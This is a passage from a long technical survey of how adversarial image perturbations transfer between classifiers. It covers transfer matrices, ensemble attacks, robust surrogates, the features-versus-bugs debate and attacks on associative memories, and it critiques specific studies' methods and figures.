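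| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| **ConvNeXt-B** | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| **ViT-B** | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| **Swin-B** | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

Each row of the matrix is a surrogate and each column is a target. The diagonal contains the white-box attacks, where surrogate and target are the same network, and the other cells contain the transfer attacks. The matrix isn't symmetric. Images made with Swin-B fooled ViT-B 13.6% of the time, but images made with ViT-B fooled Swin-B only 5.4% of the time.

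Transferred attacks rarely fooled ConvNeXt-B, but even the white-box attack, which targets the network directly, succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also divide each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate. For attacks from Swin-B, the result is 15% against ConvNeXt-B and 32% against ViT-B, about a twofold difference, while the original transfer rates differ sixfold.

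They used only images that every tested network had classified correctly before the attack. Many researchers don't, so their transfer matrices also count images that the target network would have misclassified anyway. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) appear to have run into this problem in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, which tested seven networks on four collections of medical images, with seven attacks and five budgets. They conclude that transformers tend to share their weaknesses, because average transfer rates were 91.1% to 93.4% between transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

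The networks had learned from ImageNet, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on the medical images. Three of the collections have five, seven and nine classes, so a classifier that guesses at random is wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time without any attack. Increasing the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, raised transfer between the convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%, most likely because most of the errors were there before the attack. These matrices are therefore weak evidence about transfer.

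The budget and the definition of success can also change the results greatly. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks on a normally trained ResNet-50 and tested them on three other normally trained networks. The table compares projected gradient descent with OPS, which applies various transformations to the image while computing the attack, making the result less dependent on the details of the surrogate.

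| Goal and budget | Projected gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted, 16/255** | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| **Untargeted, 4/255** | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| **Targeted, 16/255** | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| **Targeted, 4/255** | 0.0% | 0.3% |

All eight attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 itself. Across the same four networks, the transfer rate ranged from 0% to 72%, depending on the attack, the budget and the goal.

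Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that untargeted success at 16/255 often reflects general damage to the picture rather than a weakness that the networks share, but damage can't be the whole explanation. Projected gradient descent had the same budget and fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time, so the size of the change isn't enough by itself. With a thousand ImageNet labels, a damaged picture would get the attacker's chosen label by chance about 0.1% of the time, while OPS reached 11.7%. Still, OPS may use its budget in a way that disrupts more of the picture, so the smaller budget is the better test.

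### Early experiments and a formula

Szegedy and others (2013) reported that adversarial inputs can transfer between networks in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, one of the papers that started the recent interest in such inputs. They trained networks with different layers on handwritten digits, and also trained separate networks on each half of the training images. Many images they altered to fool one network also fooled the others, including networks trained on the other half of the data.

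Liu and others (2016) moved to large ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted attacks transferred easily, but the target almost never gave the label that the attacker had chosen. They improved on this by attacking several networks at once. If $p_i(t \mid x')$ is the probability that network $i$ assigns to the chosen label $t$, the attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

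$$-\log\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(t \mid x')\Bigr) + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and the last term penalises distance from the original image $x$. A change that exploits a quirk of one network does little for the others, so the attacker gains more from changes that work on several of them. Liu and others built attacks on four networks and tested them on a fifth, and targeted transfer became much more common.

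A test of transfer needs the fifth network, which was not in the ensemble. Curl and colleagues report that an ensemble attack transferred 92.3% of the time, compared with about 81% for attacks built on single networks. But their ensemble combined all the surrogates in a family, and the targets came from the same family, so each target seems to have been in the ensemble already. The 92.3% would then measure success against a known list of classifiers, as in Perdomo and Singer's experiments, rather than transfer to a new one.

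In the study that also produced the counterexample with linear and quadratic models, Tramèr and others (2017) counted the perpendicular directions in which an attacker can move an image to fool a network, and how many of these two networks share. Moving the image along the gradient raises the network's loss fastest. If a tenth of that rise is enough to cause an error, a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 also works. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so up to a hundred of them can meet this condition. For one pair of networks trained on handwritten digits, Tramèr and others found an average of about 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled the second network.

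Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this picture into a formula. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original image, and $g$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. An attacker with a straight-line budget $\varepsilon$ moves the image that far along $\hat g$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

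$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along $g$ itself and raise the loss by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$. The cosine is therefore exactly the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer.

Suppose $\lVert g \rVert$ is 4, the cosine is 0.3, and the target makes an error once its loss has risen by 1. With a budget of 0.5, the white-box attack raises the loss by 2 and succeeds, while the transferred attack raises it by 0.6 and fails. With a budget of 1, the transferred attack raises it by 1.2 and also succeeds. The larger budget changes the entry in the matrix from failure to success, although the networks are no more alike.

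Two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues use to predict transfer are in the formula: the size of the target's gradient and the alignment of the two gradients. The third is how much the surrogate's loss at the attacked input would change if somebody retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of data. They measure it as a variance over training sets $D$,

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\hat\ell^{\,2}\bigr] - \bigl(\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\hat\ell\,\bigr]\bigr)^2,$$

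where $\hat\ell$ is the surrogate's loss. If $V$ is large, the attack may have climbed a peak that exists only because of the particular examples in the surrogate's training set. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models usually make better surrogates, and they attribute this to a smoother and more stable loss.

They also distinguish attacks that use the whole budget from attacks that make the smallest change that fools the surrogate. A smallest-change attack stops just past the surrogate's boundary between two labels. If the target's boundary is even slightly farther away, the attack fails on the target, so a study that uses such attacks will find less transfer.

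The formula is less reliable for large budgets, because a network's loss may curve a lot between the original image and the altered one. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient size and variance are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Alignment can be compared across algorithms, but computing it exactly requires the target's gradient, which the attacker doesn't have.

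### Architecture or training data?

By 2026 researchers had published more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer, many of them tested under different conditions. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these attacks and re-ran them under common settings, mostly with a normally trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. In these tests some attacks did not beat established ones, which suggests that the original comparisons had been unfair.

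The table shows four of the simpler attacks. The last two columns give the average success rates over the three other convolutional networks and the four transformers in the benchmark.

| Attack made with ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One large step** | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| **Ten small steps** | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| **Ten steps with momentum** | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
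| **Ten steps with momentum and nearby gradients** | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% |

Taking ten steps doubles the success rate on the surrogate but makes transfer worse. The extra steps probably fit details of the surrogate's loss that the other networks don't share, much as a model can overfit its training data. Momentum carries earlier steps forward, which gives more weight to directions that recur. The last attack also uses gradients at nearby images, which favours directions that don't depend on the exact pixel values.

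These refinements also make architecture matter less. With ten plain steps, the attack succeeds 2.4 times as often on the other convolutional networks as on the transformers. With the last attack in the table, the ratio falls to 1.4. GRA, another attack in the benchmark, reached 83.3% on the convolutional networks and 63.0% on the transformers. A low success rate between a convolutional network and a transformer may therefore mean that the attack was weak, not that the two networks have little in common.

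The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including errors a network would have made without an attack. Such errors probably make up most of the successes recorded against the adversarially trained network. That network erred on 39.7% of images after the plain ten-step attack and on 41.9% after the last attack in the table, although the last attack did far better than the plain one against all seven normally trained targets.

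The benchmark compares architectures but doesn't vary the networks' training data. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied both to separate their effects. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They trained one detector for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes (four types of manipulation and a mixture of all four). This gave 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

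They then altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, with a budget of 8/255, to make them pass as authentic. They did this with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, and with CW-EOT, which searches for changes that still work when the picture is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or covered in noise. They counted successes only on pictures that the target had recognised as manipulated before the alteration.

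Mamede and colleagues estimated the effect of architecture by comparing pairs of detectors that share an architecture with pairs that don't, holding both detectors' pretraining and deepfake data fixed. They estimated the effects of the other factors similarly. The table gives the estimated increase in transfer, in percentage points.

| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
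| **Exact architecture** | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| **Only the broad family (convolutional or transformer)** | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| **Pretraining** | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| **Type of deepfake in the training data** | 3.2 | 19.0 |

Every factor helps, but architecture matters most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data matter most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same architecture may respond similarly to very local changes, while detectors trained on similar data may rely on the same cues. An attack that has to survive small rotations would then tend to use those cues. They did not measure gradients or internal features, so this remains a guess. They also trained each detector only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

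The large effect of pretraining matters in practice because developers often adapt a public network to their own task. An attacker can download the same public network even if the developers keep the finished detector secret.

The effect of training data is weak evidence about learning rules, because two detectors that differ only in the deepfakes they learned from were trained with the same rule.

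### Attacks made with robust networks

Adversarial training changes the training procedure but not the architecture or the original photographs, so it is a better test of whether an attack's success depends on the learning rule. Two recent studies of its effect seem at first to disagree.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version, and tested them on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image. The table gives the targets' accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

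| | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| **Attack from normally trained surrogates** | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| **Attack from adversarially trained surrogates** | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both normally and adversarially trained targets, but the advantage was much larger against adversarially trained targets. Attacks from normally trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of those targets by about 16 percentage points, compared with 51 for attacks from adversarially trained surrogates.

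Adversarially trained surrogates have a small advantage against normally trained targets, but normally trained surrogates did better in some cases where the surrogate and target were closely related. For example, the attack from a normally trained DenseNet121 reduced the larger DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while the attack from an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. The same happened between two EfficientNets and between two vision transformers. An attacker who knows the target's family and knows that it was trained normally may be better off with a normally trained surrogate.

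Wang, Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found very little transfer between a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. With projected gradient descent, images made with the normal network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and images made with the robust network fooled the normal one 5.6% of the time. With six other attacks, including OPS, the rates were at most 2.2% from the normal network to the robust one and 6.4% from the robust network to the normal one.

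The experiments differ in almost every respect that affects a transfer matrix.

| | Awad and colleagues | Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | 16/255 | 4/255 |
| **Networks** | four small surrogates, eight larger targets | one architecture, trained in two ways |
| **Images** | all, including those misclassified before the attack | only those that all the networks classified correctly |
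| **Measure** | accuracy left after the attack | share of images that fool the target |

These results do not conflict. Awad and colleagues rank surrogates at a large budget, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues measure how often attacks succeed at a small one, and a better surrogate can still have a low success rate. At 16/255 Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found strong transfer from a robust network. Images made with an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four normally trained networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for images made with a normal ResNet-50. (The two surrogates also have different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.)

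The budget probably matters so much because a robust network ignores many faint patterns. To fool it, the attacker has to disturb larger parts of the object, which requires a bigger change. Other networks also use these parts. Awad and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of an ostrich. Their adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the normal one relied on feather texture and patches of background. This is only one example, but it fits the numbers.

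Awad and colleagues' budget of 16/255 is also far above the range in which their robust networks resist direct attacks. They trained these networks against changes of up to 2/255, and a direct attack at 5/255 already reduced accuracy to between 3% and 13%. The success of a well-chosen attack at 16/255 is therefore less surprising than the fact that attacks from normal surrogates, at the same budget, left the robust targets with three quarters of their original accuracy.

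The small budget makes it easier to judge whether robust networks share weaknesses. In the matrix of four robust classifiers at the start of this section, transfer averaged 5.8%, compared with 2.8% for attacks from a normal ResNet-50 on other normal networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients directly. For each colour value in a picture, they recorded whether raising it would noticeably raise the loss, noticeably lower it, or do neither, and measured how well the networks' maps agreed. Agreement was close to zero for any pair that included a normal network and positive for pairs of robust networks. This fits Demontis and colleagues' second factor, alignment.

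The same pattern appeared in systems that answer questions about pictures. The systems shared a language model and differed only in the image encoder, the network that processes the picture. Images made with the normally trained encoder CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Images made with one robust encoder fooled systems with another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. The three robust encoders are adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so their shared origin may explain part of their similarity, though attacks made with CLIP itself rarely worked on them.

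Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that a successful attack on one robust defence may endanger all defences of the same family. Their strongest evidence comes from *purifiers*, programs that clean up an image before it reaches a classifier. An attack built with one purifier got past eight others between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time. But every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker already had full access to half of the target. A defender with a different classifier might do much better.

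### Shared features or separate faults?

Alignment between gradients predicts transfer, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients. Both may have learned the same real pattern in the data, which predicts the label but which people don't notice. Or each network may have its own faults, some of which happen to coincide.

Ilyas and others (2019) argued for the first answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

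$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\, f(x)\bigr] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture across the whole picture has an average agreement of 0.9 with the label. If an attacker can lower the agreement by 3 with tiny changes to thousands of pixels, the average falls to −2.1. The texture is a useful feature but not a robust one, and a network that relies on it will be accurate on ordinary pictures but easy to fool.

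To test whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and others carried out an experiment with relabelled data.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly until the network gave it a different, chosen label.
3. They replaced the correct label with the chosen one. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now have the label "cat".
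4. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

When Ilyas and others chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that the alterations were not merely faults of the first network, because the new network should then have learned nothing useful.

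In a stricter version, every image got the label of the next class in the list, so all the dogs had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would then give ordinary photographs the same wrong labels and score below 10%. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the classes of ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and others then trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these pictures were also the ones most often fooled by attacks made against a ResNet-50. If two networks learn the same fragile features, an attack that changes those features will fool both. Five architectures are not many, but the result is what we would expect if attacks transfer for this reason.

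Nakkiran (2019) replied with *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed the attack so that it had to fool one network while other networks, trained separately on the same task, still classified the image correctly. Such images exist, and they generally don't transfer. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. These alterations therefore seem to exploit faults of a single model.

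He also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to tell black squares from white squares. The pictures contained a little noise and some of the training labels were wrong. A network trained on this task was still vulnerable to small attacks because it had memorised the wrong labels.

Nakkiran disproved the claim that every adversarial input depends on features in the data, but his results support the link between features and transfer. A new network can learn from the attacks that transfer, but not from those built not to transfer. Both kinds of attack can fool the same network, so how often a network can be fooled doesn't determine how often its attacks transfer.

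The success of a model-independent attack depends a good deal on how widely networks share the fragile features. Ilyas and others had used supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict a label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and others, 2023) also tested such features with contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different views of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The fragile features were far less useful under these objectives than under supervised learning, while robust features and ordinary images remained useful. Li and others describe the fragile features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

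If that is right, even an attack that fools every ordinary image classifier may work only because they all learned to predict labels. But Li and others tested how useful the features were for learning, not whether an attack worked on each kind of model. A network may be sensitive to a pattern even if it could not have learned a task from that pattern.

Gupta, Schaeffer and others (2025) located a different limit to transfer in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They compared attacks that change the input with attacks that change a network's *internal representation*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A small example shows why the two might behave differently. Suppose one network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot h(x)$. A second network rotates everything by a matrix $Q$: its internal numbers are $Qh(x)$ and its output weights are $Qw$.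 Rotation preserves the product, so

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh(x)) = w \cdot h(x)$$

for every image. An altered image that fools one of these networks always fools the other. But suppose the attacker reaches inside and adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal numbers. The output of the first network changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and that of the second by $(Qw) \cdot \delta$. If $\delta$ points along $w$, the list has a thousand numbers and the rotation is random, the effect on the second network is typically only about 3% of the effect on the first.

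Their experiments with image classifiers were consistent with this. Attacks on internal representations worked as well as ordinary attacks on inputs against the network they were made for, but did not transfer to other networks. In models that process text and images, such attacks could transfer when the internal representations were aligned closely enough. Transfer therefore requires the networks to have something in common. For attacks on inputs, the networks share the input, but they must also respond to it in similar ways.

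### Networks outside the matrix

Transfer matrices usually contain averages, and an average doesn't show whether the same altered image fools every network. If an attack fools each of three networks on 60% of the images, the share that fools all three could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. In Perdomo and Singer's experiment, for example, the attack built on one network almost never fooled all five networks with the same photograph.

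Success rates are much higher when only one of several attempts has to work. In the deepfake experiment, the average transfer rate from one detector to another was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues also counted a picture as a success if any of its altered versions, from any surrogate and either attack, fooled the target. By that measure, the average success rate was 96.4%. It was still 64.5% when they excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or had been trained on all the deepfakes used to train the target.

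Those figures are a good reason not to call a detector robust just because attacks from one surrogate failed. But the version that works may depend on the picture and the target, and an attacker who can't query the target doesn't know which one to send. The high rates therefore suggest that nearly every detector has some attack that beats it, but not that one attack beats them all.

Even if an attack fools every network in a transfer experiment, other networks may resist it. Suppose an attack fools all of 20 networks drawn at random from a large population. This would happen about one time in twenty even if 14% of the population resisted the attack. Researchers also don't draw networks at random from all possible learning rules. They mostly download popular architectures trained by gradient descent to predict labels on a few well-known collections of photographs, and these networks have more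 in common than learning rules in general.

A single failure is enough to show that a particular attack does not succeed against every learning rule. At a budget of 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues' attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every image, but fooled an adversarially trained one on one image in 250.

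## Experiments across unlike learning methods, and with people

Researchers look beyond ordinary neural networks by making images that fool one kind of model and testing them on a model that works quite differently. They have tried this with decision trees, associative memories, simulated quantum circuits and people.

### Five methods, one set of digits

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five kinds of classifier on the same 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST:

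- a *neural network* with convolutional layers;
- *logistic regression*, which scores each possible digit with a weighted sum of the pixel values;
- a linear *support vector machine*, which also uses weighted sums but keeps the boundary as far as possible from the training images on either side;
- a *decision tree*, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether one particular pixel is brighter than some value;
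- *nearest neighbours*, which goes by the labels of the most similar training images.

They altered test digits to fool each of the five models, then tested the altered digits on all five and on their majority vote. The attacks on the neural network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, about eight times the usual limit for colour photographs. But in the pairing calculations, two classes of digits did not merge until the limit reached about half the range, so these attacks were probably too small to defeat every classifier.

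Logistic regression was one of the best surrogates. The table shows how often its images fooled other targets.

| Target | Errors on images made with logistic regression |
|---|---|
| **Linear support vector machine** | 91.4% |
| **Decision tree** | 87.4% |
| **Majority vote of the five** | 44.1% |
| **Neural network** | at most 38.3% |

The neural network's error rate ranged from 0.8% to 38.3%, depending on which surrogate the images came from. So no attack built on a single surrogate made all five methods misclassify more than 38.3% of the digits, because the network classified the rest correctly.

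The 91.4% is less impressive than it looks, because logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both draw flat boundaries through the same data, and such classifiers share attack directions. In a related experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Attacks transferred more than 94% of the time between logistic regression models, but as little as 49% of the time between some pairs of neural networks. A logistic regression model can therefore be more similar to a linear support vector machine than one neural network is to another.

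The decision tree is a better example of an unlike learning method, and it was the easiest to fool. Images from every surrogate fooled it at least 47.2% of the time. But a tree can be fragile without sharing any weakness with the surrogate. Each of its tests depends on a single pixel, so pushing one of those pixels past its threshold sends the image down another branch. A change of a quarter of the pixel range might do this often, whichever model it was designed for.

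Another experiment by Papernot and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained neural networks to imitate each model by querying it for labels. The imitations agreed with the other four models on 77% to 89% of test digits, but with the tree on only 49% to 63%, even though the tree was easy to fool.

Adversarial images also seem to transfer better from the neural network to the tree than the other way around. Images made with the network fooled the tree at least 47.2% of the time, while images made with the tree fooled the network at most 38.3% of the time. However, the attack on the tree stops after changing a few pixels, and the size of the change can't be adjusted. In total, it changed images about a tenth as much as the other attacks did, so the difference in transfer may have little to do with the two learning methods.

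An attacker who can query the target can do better than these figures suggest. Papernot and colleagues had Amazon's machine-learning service train a digit classifier, which turned out to use logistic regression and classified 92.2% of unaltered digits correctly. They used 800 queries to train a neural network to imitate it, and images made with that network fooled Amazon's classifier 87.4% of the time. Images made with a logistic regression imitation fooled it 96.2% of the time. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of its range, slightly more than in the experiments above.

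### Forty digits and an associative memory

Logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks all adjust their weights to reduce a loss. An associative memory instead recalls stored patterns. The classic version is the *Hopfield network*, in which each pixel $s_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ and every pair of pixels has a connection of strength $W_{ij}$. To recall a pattern, the network flips pixels one at a time whenever that lowers the energy

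$$E(s) = -\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, s_i s_j,$$

until no flip lowers it further. The *Hebbian* learning rule makes stored patterns into low points of this energy by strengthening the connection between two pixels when they agree in a pattern and weakening it when they differ.

Musunuru and colleagues, whose paper defines model-dependent attacks, used a version of this network that starts with Hebbian weights and then corrects them. The correction randomly flips pixels of a stored pattern and checks that the pattern has lower energy than its neighbours. They altered 40 MNIST digits to fool an ordinary dense neural network, then gave the altered digits to the corrected memory network. They concluded that the attack mostly failed and that this "proves the model dependence of adversarial attacks".

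The printed result doesn't support this conclusion. The paper gives the number of misclassified images as 0.7, which cannot be a count. If 0.7 is a share, the memory got 28 of the 40 images wrong and the attack transferred well. If it is a percentage, it is about a quarter of one image. It would fit the conclusion if it were the share that the memory got right, or an average over repeated runs, but the paper mentions neither.

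The paper also omits the memory's error rate on unaltered digits, which may well be high. A Hopfield network with Hebbian weights can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or 108 patterns for an image of 784 pixels. As McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) explain in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, it does worse when the patterns resemble each other, as images of the same digit do, because they interfere in the weights. Similar patterns can also merge into a *prototype*, a typical example that the network never saw. That might help it recognise a 3, but it makes a test on unaltered digits more necessary. The correction step may reduce the interference, though the paper doesn't show by how much.

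The attack may also have failed for a simpler reason. A network whose pixels are only $+1$ or $-1$ needs black-and-white images, and rounding a grey digit to black and white erases any change that doesn't move a pixel past the midpoint. If the experiment included this step, the rounding could have defeated the attack before the image reached the memory. An ordinary neural network would then need the same rounding for a fair comparison.

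Musunuru and colleagues argue that most attacks fail on the memory because it doesn't learn by gradient-based optimisation. But a transferred attack requires only the surrogate's gradient. Decision trees have no useful gradient either, and they were the easiest targets in the five-method experiment.

Even a clear result would have supported only a narrow conclusion. If none of the 40 images had fooled the memory, the true success rate could still plausibly have been as high as 7%. A low success rate would show only that *this attack* depends on the learner. The claim that attacks are always model-dependent is true only if every attack has some learner that resists it, including attacks designed against the memory or against the memory and the network together. The patching argument already gives such a learner for any fixed input, and testing 40 digits does not strengthen that argument.

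### Associative memories with higher powers

A much better experiment on associative memory came three years earlier. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, studied a classifier that compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns, called memories. Each memory votes for some digits and against others. To a first approximation, the score for digit $k$ is

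$$\text{score}_k(v) \approx \sum_{\mu} c_{\mu k}\, \max\bigl(0,\; \xi^\mu \cdot v\bigr)^{\,n-1},$$

where $v$ is the image, $\xi^\mu$ is a memory, $c_{\mu k}$ is that memory's vote for digit $k$, and $n$ is the *energy power*. When $n$ is 2, this is an ordinary network with ReLU neurons. When $n$ is large, the closest memory outweighs all the others.

Suppose one memory supports the correct digit and matches the image with strength 10, while eight memories support a wrong digit and match with strength 1 each. The attacker makes a faint change to the image that raises each of those eight matches to strength 2 and leaves the correct memory's match at 10.

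| Total support | $n = 2$ | $n = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct digit** | 10 | $10^{29}$ |
| **Wrong digit, before the attack** | 8 | 8 |
| **Wrong digit, after the attack** | 16 | about $4 \times 10^{9}$ |

At $n = 2$ the eight small changes add up and change the answer, but at $n = 30$ they hardly matter. The attacker would instead have to raise the wrong memories to a strength of more than 9, which means making the image look much more like a different digit. Gradient-trained networks and nearest neighbours differed in the same way on clustered data.

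Krotov and Hopfield trained models with powers of 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST. Their error rates on clean digits were 1.5%, 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.8%, so the higher powers reduced accuracy only slightly. For each model, they moved every test digit towards the label the model ranked second and stopped one step past the boundary between the two labels. They then tested all four models on each set of 10,000 altered digits.

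Images made against the $n = 2$ model also fooled the $n = 3$ model, and vice versa, but the $n = 30$ model classified 97% of these images correctly, only slightly below its 98.2% on clean digits. Each of the four models, including the $n = 30$ model, misclassified about 99% of the images made against it, as the method guarantees.

The adversarial images made against the low-power models resembled the original digit with faint speckles, while those made against the $n = 30$ model looked like two digits blended together, or like one digit with a faint second digit over it. The $n = 30$ images also fooled the low-power models, but Krotov and Hopfield don't consider this a weakness, because people would misclassify many of them too. If a picture is halfway between a 3 and an 8, labeling it "8" isn't clearly an error.

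The 97% probably overstates how well the $n = 30$ model would resist a determined attacker, because attacks that stop just past the surrogate's boundary tend to transfer poorly. But the same kind of image did transfer between the $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ models, so the attack's weakness cannot fully explain the 97%. An attack that continued up to a fixed budget would measure resistance more fairly.

All four models also learned their weights by *backpropagation*, the standard method of computing gradients from the output layer back to the input. The experiment therefore shows that the attack's success depends on the form of the classifier, but not that a different learning rule would help. When Krotov and Hopfield put higher powers into ordinary networks, these resisted attacks better than ReLU networks but worse than the full associative memory, so the power accounts for only part of the effect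 of the classifier's form.

Krotov and Hopfield also tested the models on images generated from random noise. The $n = 2$ model gave its own speckled images an average confidence of 98.5%, and the $n = 3$ model was also confident about them. The $n = 20$ and $n = 30$ models gave them about 10%, the same as an even guess among ten digits. Krotov and Hopfield suggest pairing a high-$n$ model with a more accurate one, so that the high-$n$ model can reject inputs that don't look like any digit.

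### Why stored prototypes resist attack

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of this resistance. A memory stores many noisy examples of one hidden pattern and must recover that pattern from a damaged copy. The attacker replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the hidden pattern's entries with those of a single stored example, trying to make the memory settle on that example instead.

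The damaged copy matches the hidden pattern on a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its entries, and the example on the rest, apart from chance agreements that cancel out. With interaction power $p$, the example pulls with a strength proportional to $\varepsilon^{p-1}$. All the examples together pull towards the hidden pattern with a strength proportional to $a(1-\varepsilon)^{p-1}$, where $a$ grows with their number. The memory recovers the hidden pattern as long as the second pull is stronger, which holds for every attack smaller than

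$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{a^{1/(p-1)}}{1 + a^{1/(p-1)}}.$$

For $p = 4$, an attacker must replace a third of the entries when $a$ is ⅛, half when $a$ is 1, and two thirds when $a$ is 8. Thériault's simulations with 1,024 entries agree well with the formula.

This describes a memory whose stored examples hardly resemble the hidden pattern, so settling on one of them is an error. If the data are less noisy, each example is close to the hidden pattern, so an attacker can still push the memory towards one, but the result is nearly the right answer. Thériault suggests that this is why Krotov and Hopfield's models resist attack at high powers, where most of their memories look like whole digits, but not at low powers, where the memories are fragments that many digits share.

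The model has only one hidden pattern, so it cannot represent an attack that turns one class into another, as Thériault acknowledges. It also covers only attacks made directly on the memory, so it helps explain why those attacks need large, meaningful changes but doesn't predict how often an attack made on another learner will transfer.

### Learning without backpropagation

One could test whether backpropagation itself matters by comparing models that differ only in how they learn. *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2026) partly does this by comparing three memory models, each of which had to reproduce photographs it had memorised.

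One of the three is a *predictive coding* network. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusts each connection using the local prediction error. The second is the researchers' own design, which stores compressed images in a Hopfield-style memory. It trains that memory without gradients, by rotating the weight matrices until the forward and backward signals line up. The third is a modern Hopfield network trained by gradient descent.

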